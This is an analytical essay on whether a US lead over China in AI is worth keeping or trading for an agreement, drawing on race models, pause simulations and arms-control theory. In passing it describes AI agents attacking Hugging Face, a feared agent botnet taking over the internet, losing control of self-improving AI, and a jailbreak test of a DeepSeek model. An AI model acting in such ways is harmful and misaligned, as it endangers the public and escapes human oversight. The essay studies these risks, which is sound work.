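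For the fourth premise, they distinguish two levels of power. At the lower level, a country could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed an enemy's power grids and water systems. At the higher level, a strategic monopoly, it could also remove a rival's ability to strike back. AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence work. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible. Decades of effort and money have not produced a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack.

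### The adoption argument

Many critics doubt that a better model would give one country power over another. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as steam engines and electricity, shift power between countries slowly. The country that uses the technology in the most industries gains the most, even if another country invented it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it trained many engineers, who spread new machinery through its factories. Germany was stronger in some of the most advanced industries, such as chemicals, but gained less. The change took decades, and on that scale a lead of six months would hardly matter.

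Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. A country that wants AI-driven drones needs minerals, factories, energy, trained units and a way to move them to the fighting, and a higher benchmark score doesn't provide any of these. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. The advantage would have to hold up reliably outside tests and against the other side's countermeasures, and last beyond the next model release.

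China's government already puts much of its AI effort into adoption. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes its AI Plus programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. Anthropic, a strong supporter of the American lead, concedes in *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China, that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

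But Anthropic also argues that some military abilities need almost no time to adopt. If a new model is better at finding software flaws or coordinating drones, a government could deploy it "in weeks, not years". As a defensive example, the company cites the makers of the Firefox browser, who fixed more security bugs in one month with access to its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably have looked for flaws just as quickly. The argument that adoption takes time is therefore much weaker for hacking, which runs on existing computers, than for drones, which someone has to build.

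It might also fail if AI systems did much of the work of adoption. Adoption would then be limited by how many AI workers a country's chips could run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) regards compute as the real American advantage. He puts US compute at about nine times China's and expects the advantage to matter more as AI improves, because the same chips will be able to run more AI researchers, more AI workers and, if necessary, more military systems. On this view, an agreement that shared methods but left the chips alone would give up fairly little of the American lead.

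Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies shared the ninefold advantage equally, each would have only a little more than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project.

### Whether AI progress is feeding on itself

The first two premises depend on AI research automating itself, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He pointed to accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies know their own research best, but they also benefit when investors believe progress is speeding up.

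Research that AI speeds up is different from research that AI does without people, and Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for the second. By November 2026, Amodei was saying that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of his company. So the first premise was not yet true then, even according to Amodei, who takes it very seriously.

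The gap between the two countries is a rough outside check on whether automated research is already greatly speeding up the leader's progress. If it were, China should be falling further behind, but most estimates between April and December put its lag at six to eight months, which does not look like a runaway lead. The check could miss an acceleration if both countries sped up together, because the lag in months would stay the same while the capability gap grew. It could also miss one because American companies may be using better models internally than outsiders can test.

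All five premises have to be true for the conclusion to follow. An official who gave each one a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of a decisive advantage at about 8%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show how moderate doubts about each premise become serious doubt about the conclusion. Even an 8% chance of dominating the world, or of being dominated, would be far too large for a government to ignore.

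The fifth premise is a particular problem for anyone who wants a lead for this purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people let AI research run by itself at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". If they are right, the process that would make a short lead decisive would usually leave nobody able to use the lead.

### Influence over rules and markets

Anthropic's main argument for a lead is that it brings customers and allies, and that these bring influence over the rules for AI. Anthropic also argues that rules made by democracies will make AI safer and harder to use for repression. This case for a lead does not depend on defeating China.

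It illustrates this with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped most copying, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China does not match 2028's newest American models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market and strengthen the lead. In the second scenario, Washington has not acted and China is only a few months behind. Chinese companies sell cheaper models and build data centres across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. Authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models let them automate repression on a large scale.

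The lead in the first scenario would be hard to achieve. IFP estimates that sixteen times China's compute gives a lead of about 13 months, so ending all copying might bring the United States to the lower end of Anthropic's range. By the same arithmetic, a 24-month lead from compute alone would take about 170 times China's compute. Anthropic cites a study in which the American compute advantage is roughly 11 to 1 if controls become stricter, which would give a lead of about 11 months. The ratio might still grow, since according to another analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Automated research could also widen the lead, but the scenario would then depend on the disputed premises about AI improving itself.

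Even a large lead might not win the markets. In Anthropic's second scenario, Chinese companies gain customers because their models are cheap, good enough, and can be run on customers' own machines. A better American model does not remove those advantages. Kumari cites figures from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, which suggest that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the American cost. In an opinion piece replying to Anthropic, The Daily Wire argued that export controls cannot make the world depend on American technology, and said they had failed to do so in telecommunications. It also accused Anthropic of using China to justify regulation that would entrench the company's position.

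Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the argument, because the policies it recommends would hold back cheaper competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that in September the company was ahead of its American rivals, preparing to sell shares to the public, and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Others in the industry have also promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025 to tell him that America must win the "AI War". Less than two months later, Wang was a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against trying to win it outright. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check each step of its argument, though it does not make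 the argument false.

The last step in the argument is that democratic leadership would make AI safer, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8% for American models. The test shows a big difference in protection against misuse, but it is weaker evidence about whether developers can control their own systems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American. The American government also may not want stricter rules. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy".

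Anthropic is probably right that a country with much weaker models would have less say over how the world uses AI. But an arms control agreement would also set rules for AI, and the United States would help write them. Trading the lead for an agreement would therefore preserve some of the influence the lead was supposed to provide, but not the profits.

### Time for safety

A leader can also use its margin to slow down and take precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that the whole industry do this, for two reasons. First, AI is increasingly used to build AI, which he fears could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

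Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes "even an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with China.

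Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In passages that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He says Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided those risks, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

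A country with a bigger lead can therefore take more care. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and act against smuggling, theft and unauthorised copying. According to Kumari, he believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

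Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as something humans might lose control of when he discusses safety, but as a tool the Chinese state would control when he discusses China. The two fears are compatible, because AI could turn out either way and a government has to prepare for both. But Bauschard's point affects how much weight each fear deserves, because the more likely it is that nobody can control very capable AI, the less it matters which country builds it first.

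The plan also assumes the margin is long enough. China's catch-up time might be about 12 months, twice its present lag, so the United States may be able to slow down somewhat more than Amodei's rule allows. But a full year would only reach the lower end of his "extra year or two". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even two years would fall far short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No lead the United States could plausibly build would cover that, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably needed.

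Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this view assumes careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. He accepts that they mostly are for today's systems, but doubts that they will be for superintelligence. No experiment can settle this yet, because nobody has a superintelligence to test. The answer greatly affects the value of a lead, because a lead could provide all the time alignment needs if that is one year, but only a small part of it if that is ten.

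### Spending the margin once

Anthropic has already given up some of its own lead by delaying its models. It held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In November he announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and other news articles reported. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or see when training begins. A rival government could not check these things either, so it might give an American company no credit for slowing down.

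Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the same announcement, also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained two such models a year, the longer wait would affect four to six months of each year. The actual delay to research would probably be much shorter, since the company could continue the work with older models.

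A country can use each month of its lead only once. Suppose the United States has 12 months of catch-up time and stops for three of them to test its newest models. In Gan's example, China would close about 41% of the capability gap, and nine months of catch-up time would remain. The United States could rebuild the gap by returning to full speed, and would recover half of the loss in about five months under Gan's simple formula. But it would then be racing again with more capable systems than before, and if superintelligence were close, it might not have five months.

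Using a lead for safety therefore competes with using it for power. A leader that wants a decisive advantage has to start automated research well before its rival, and every month of testing shortens that head start, so a government can't count the same six months both as time for safety and as a route to dominance. Both uses also require the same chips and people. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

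If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, and each could check that the other had done so, the United States would get time for safety without using up its lead. An agreement could replace a lead more easily for this purpose than for any other.

### The lead as a danger to its holder

A country that appears close to a decisive advantage gives its rival a reason to act first. If China believed the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, or to lose control of an AI that would threaten everyone, it might consider waiting more dangerous than sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains both countries. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, any country that bids aggressively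 for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data, the model weights or the chips, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
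4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or begins a wider conflict.

They think the defender could not protect itself well. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

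Leaders have considered preventive attacks on new weapons before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not strike, although it was far stronger. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Beijing is certainly suspicious of the lead. KPBS reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, but a hostile editorial is weak evidence that Beijing would be willing to attack.

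In a 2025 commentary for RAND, an American policy institute, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a country would strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone, because of what its leaders think the project will become. They might strike too early, at a harmless project, or wait too long.

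It is also hard to see when a project becomes threatening. A new missile base shows up on satellite images, but a laboratory could automate its research inside data centres that already serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project breaks the agreed limits, though they call this idea speculative.

Sabotage might only delay a project, because the developers would still have their knowledge and perhaps copies of the model. The United States has several leading developers and far more chips than China, so China would have to damage many sites to gain much time. Open sabotage would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, but it cannot deter the United States if the United States never notices it.

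These objections make MAIM less convincing as a stable peace, but a large lead still isn't safe, since a rival that misjudges the situation may attack anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they think it gives both countries a reason to accept verification. If they are right, letting China see more of American AI development, or catch up a little, could protect the United States as well as weaken it.

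### How the value depends on speed and control

The strongest case for keeping a lead assumes that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow and that people will still keep it under control. Few people believe both. In the table below, "fast" means that AI automates AI research and years of progress take months. "Slow" means that progress continues at roughly its past pace. AI is "controllable" if developers can learn in time how to make it follow their intentions.

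| | Power over the rival | Rules and markets | Time for safety | Danger of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast and controllable** | Very valuable: a few months might become a decisive advantage | Valuable, since a dominant country could dictate the rules | Worth little, since developers need little extra time | Highest, because the rival could lose permanently and has little time to act |
| **Fast and uncontrollable** | Worthless: the leader only reaches the disaster first | Worth little unless the rules stop the race | Badly needed, but six to twelve months is probably too short | High, because the rival fears both dominance and disaster |
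| **Slow and controllable** | Modest: adoption, factories and chips matter more | The main value of a lead, though cheap rival models limit it | Worth little | Low, because the rival expects to catch up |
| **Slow and uncontrollable** | Limited by how far anyone dares to rely on the AI | Useful for spreading safety standards | Valuable, and the leader has time to rebuild its margin between pauses | Low at first, but higher as systems become more dangerous |

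## How a race affects safety, and whether a smaller lead helps

Supporters of an agreement expect it to reduce race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to cut precautions because the other may develop advanced AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race for superintelligence would leave less time to work on alignment, divert resources from safety research, and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

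An agreement can reduce this pressure by limiting what both countries do. But many versions of the exchange would also shrink the American lead, which might increase the pressure. Several mathematical models of such races give different results for the effect of a smaller lead. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the follower, so comparing them helps to show what would have to be true of China for the exchange to make AI safer.

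### A simple race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

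A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

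s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, and its safety level is Δ/e. If the lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e), the leader can be completely safe. Otherwise the follower ends up just behind, with a safety level of Δ/e − Δ.

A lead of 0.1 here means the follower could catch up by giving up a tenth of full precautions. Such a lead can't be converted into months. The table shows the probability of disaster, which is 1 − Δ/e.

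| Known lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a smaller lead makes both sides less careful. With an enmity of 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.4 to 0.1. The model implies that the danger would rise if the United States published its methods and nothing limited what either country did with them.

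Sharing might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest rivals could build trust by sharing technologies or discoveries, or by merging into joint projects. Halving the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 leaves the risk at 20% if enmity also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, but triples it to 60% if enmity stays at 0.5. Nobody has measured the enmity between the two countries, but American officials who call a Chinese lead a grave danger imply that it is high.

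The probability of disaster also depends on the number of teams. It is 67% with two teams and 83% with five if each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities. Plan A would help companies in many countries reach the frontier, which is dangerous on this model's assumptions unless the plan's shared ceiling on capability holds.

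Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to a joint limit, but their model includes no way to enforce one. The model is therefore an argument against sharing without such a limit, and gives little reason to reject an agreement that includes one.

### What each side knows about the other

Transparency would also let each country learn how far ahead or behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The next table gives the probability of disaster at different levels of knowledge, calculated from their formulas for two teams. That probability also depends on the range of capability, because a wider range makes cutting precautions less useful.

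| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. If both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the table when enmity is high, but at the lower level of enmity it is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. At both levels, it is safest if neither team knows either capability, but two countries that test each other's models every few months cannot return to that condition.

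These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a country that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably better performance brings victory. When d is 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10.

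They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then gives a larger chance of winning. They also find that when both countries' capabilities are public knowledge, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only in a very decisive race, so public knowledge is otherwise safer than private knowledge.

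*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a similar formula to show how much a country might gain by racing while its rival observes a moratorium. This 2026 model sets the safety level at 1 for a moratorium and 0.85 for racing. If one of two equally capable countries races alone, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57% when the technology is very unpredictable (an uncertainty of 0.5 in the model), and to 95% when it is much more predictable (0.05).

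Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. Frontier AI has some of both. Developers know that more compute gives better models, but nobody knows which methods will produce superintelligence. If those methods become clearer, the race will become more decisive, and it will be more dangerous for the two countries to discover that they are nearly level. An agreement that reveals capabilities should therefore set its limits before then.

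Secrecy can also make a race more dangerous. During the Second World War, American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped push the atomic bomb project forward despite concerns about its safety. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

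### When catching up makes the follower safer

A follower that catches up may also learn how to avoid disasters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, includes this possibility in a model of a race between two countries. Each country has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

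Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. If the follower wants to compete immediately, it must use the most powerful version of its AI, which it barely understands. In one of the paper's examples, each attempt has an 11% chance of causing disaster. If the follower waits until it reaches level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with only a 1% chance of disaster.

Catching up helps only if the follower would otherwise have gambled. Under the paper's main assumptions, this depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the follower's less advanced technology works:

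- If the product is high, the follower gambles while it is behind. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up and then deploys. A tie is more dangerous.
- If it is very low, both countries wait until the technology is safe.

China has capable models and, by most accounts, a tense relationship with the United States, so it could be the kind of follower that gambles. Helping it catch up might make it more careful. But China has far less compute. If Beijing thinks it has little chance of winning and is holding back for that reason, a smaller gap could encourage it to take risks it now avoids. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps. They think reducing enmity may work better, because in the model lower enmity never increases the minimum risk of disaster.

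Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion from *Racing to the Precipice* largely because they assume a follower can cause a disaster while it is behind. In the older model, the leader always wins when capabilities are known, so the follower's precautions never affect the outcome, and catching up only pushes the leader to take less care. Stafford and colleagues let the follower deploy technology it barely understands, and catching up can remove that danger. In their model, the same knowledge brings both power and safety, but an agreement could treat the two separately. Sharing faster training methods might only bring the rival closer, while sharing research on how AI systems fail could also make its systems safer.

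Even safety research can backfire if it makes a dangerous technology just safe enough to use. In an example with low enmity, both countries avoid their most powerful versions when using one carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, they use those versions throughout the race, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk. This matters less when enmity is high, because the countries may already be using their most powerful versions.

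### Sharing discoveries so that the follower stays out

A leader might also share some of its discoveries if the follower stops competing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a deal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two countries do research that brings immediate benefits and may eventually produce transformative AI. New technologies sometimes fail in ways that harm both countries. Under the deal, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

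The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a steady supply of technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one country is experimenting and the follower receives technology that the leader has already tested.

Paying the follower to stay out would not work as well. With regular payments, the leader would eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needed to pay, and the follower, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

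Whether the deal works can depend on the size of the gap. In one example, both countries accept it when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader expects to win anyway and prefers not to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep researching. When those advances are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind gives up the race, with or without a deal.

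The United States would give up much less under this deal than under Plan A, because the leader shares its progress but keeps its lead. China would have to accept permanent second place in the most important technology. The model also leaves out the danger that most worries supporters of a slowdown, which is that the leader might lose control of transformative AI. It allows for failures along the way, but treats the arrival of that AI as simply a prize for the winner and a loss for the other country. If the danger is real, guaranteeing that the leader finishes first does not make the world safe.

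### How much a pause might reduce the risk

Gan's model of a leader and a follower, which produced the catch-up times given earlier, also simulates the risk of catastrophe. In the model, danger comes both from using capable systems and from training more capable ones. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the leader's normal rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

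The table shows the simulated probability of catastrophe by the time the countries finish, where finishing means building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the first column of results, the danger from both programmes ends when either country finishes. In the second, each programme remains dangerous until its own country finishes.

| | Danger ends when one country finishes | Both programmes run to completion |
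|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These numbers are outputs of a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that an unrestrained leader has a 75% chance of catastrophe and that strict safety rules would lower it to about 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and sets the effectiveness of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk by the same amount. Much of the benefit of pausing is therefore an assumption of the model. The results also depend on how long the leader needs to finish at full speed. If it needs 36 months instead of the main scenario's 18, the risk after a mutual 24-month pause is 26% instead of 7%.

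In the first column, an agreement to pause for 12 months lowers the risk by only two percentage points more than if the leader pauses alone. The leader accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in this scenario when both countries race. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone would lose first place after 12 months, but two countries that pause together can continue for a second year, which lowers the risk to 7%.

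That figure rises to 79% when both programmes run to completion, because the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous stage after the leader has finished. The follower also learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and two years of its safety research reduce its later danger only to about 36% of the original level. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find in their own model that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser can affect safety.

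The 7% figure is right only if something stops the follower's programme from causing a catastrophe after the leader has finished. Gan suggests a defensive intervention by the winner. That would require the winner to have great power over its rival's programme, perhaps close to a decisive advantage, and many supporters of an agreement want to prevent such an advantage. The agreement could instead keep limiting the follower until its systems are also safe. A two-year pause followed by an unrestricted race would achieve much less.

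Sharing safety research could reduce the risk. Suppose the leader pauses alone for 12 months and both programmes run to completion. The risk falls from 94% to 62% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate, and to 47% if it keeps its own slower rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This is a strong argument for openness about safety, because the leader also benefits when its rival's AI is safer. The argument assumes that the follower would not respond to safer technology by taking more risks.

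A leader can also raise the risk of catastrophe by slowing down at the wrong time. Under one rule that Gan simulates, the leader does its research with an older model, much as it would under Amodei's proposed waiting period. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 68% if there is no rival, but raises the total probability from 80% to 87% if a rival is racing. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises the total to 97%. Both rules delay the leader mainly near the end, so the follower draws close when AI is most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into making AI more capable and 25% into safety throughout, the total falls to 41%.

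### How people behave in an AI race game

The models assume that competitors calculate their best choices, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest by the end won a large prize.

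Winners who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk also did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, so these findings are more tentative than a confirmed prediction would be.

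The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, which fits the idea of a frustrated follower, but the evidence is weaker. This tendency was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and it did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development.

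Many players chose unsafe development even though they could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so transparency alone did not stop them. But players also copied each other, which suggests that visible restraint by one side might encourage it in the other. The game's rules favored racing much more than real conditions may. When both players chose unsafe development, each earned twice as much in that round as when both chose safe development, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how governments would act if a disaster could kill their own citizens whoever caused it.

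### How companies have behaved

Anthropic's 2026 safety policy ties pausing to having a significant lead over competitors. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. If rivals caught up, the policy would give Anthropic less reason to pause, unless limits applied to the rivals too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026 even though they were competing, and Anthropic gave up some of its lead by holding back Mythos. A company may have its own reasons to be careful, since a serious accident could drive away customers or bring lawsuits. American companies may also mind losing to one another less than the United States would mind losing to China. In the models, lower enmity allows more caution, so the two governments might show less restraint than these companies did.

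Anthropic's delays were shorter than China's lag of six to eight months. They put the company's position among its American rivals at risk, but they did not require the United States to let China catch up. No American company has yet had to choose between taking a precaution and keeping the national lead.

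## What each degree of transparency gives away

Anything the United States showed China to prove it was keeping an agreement might also help China catch up or attack. The risk therefore depends on how much each country reveals, which could range from a warning after an accident to nearly all of its AI research.

### Why countries refuse to prove their honesty

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspections can expose a country's weaknesses. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Countries usually refuse that access because inspectors would also learn where they are weak.

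In their model, one country might build a new weapon while its rival watches for signs of it. In each period the builder can spend k on secret work, which produces the weapon with probability λ (lambda). If the work fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ (tau) and ends the deal. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, the builder keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

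S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race, and the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than after punishment. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the rival detects the work or because the weapon appears. The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating.

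Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and the secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period. The rival then needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20%, the rival needs at least an 88% chance. These numbers are invented, but AI that sped up AI research would also raise the chance of success, so monitoring that is good enough today might not be in a few years.

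The builder also needs protection, because the more its rival sees, the better the rival would do in a war or an arms race. Above some level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose that level is reached when monitoring gives the rival a 60% chance of detecting cheating. A deal is then possible if the rival needs a 33% chance, but not if it needs 88%, however the two countries divide the benefits.

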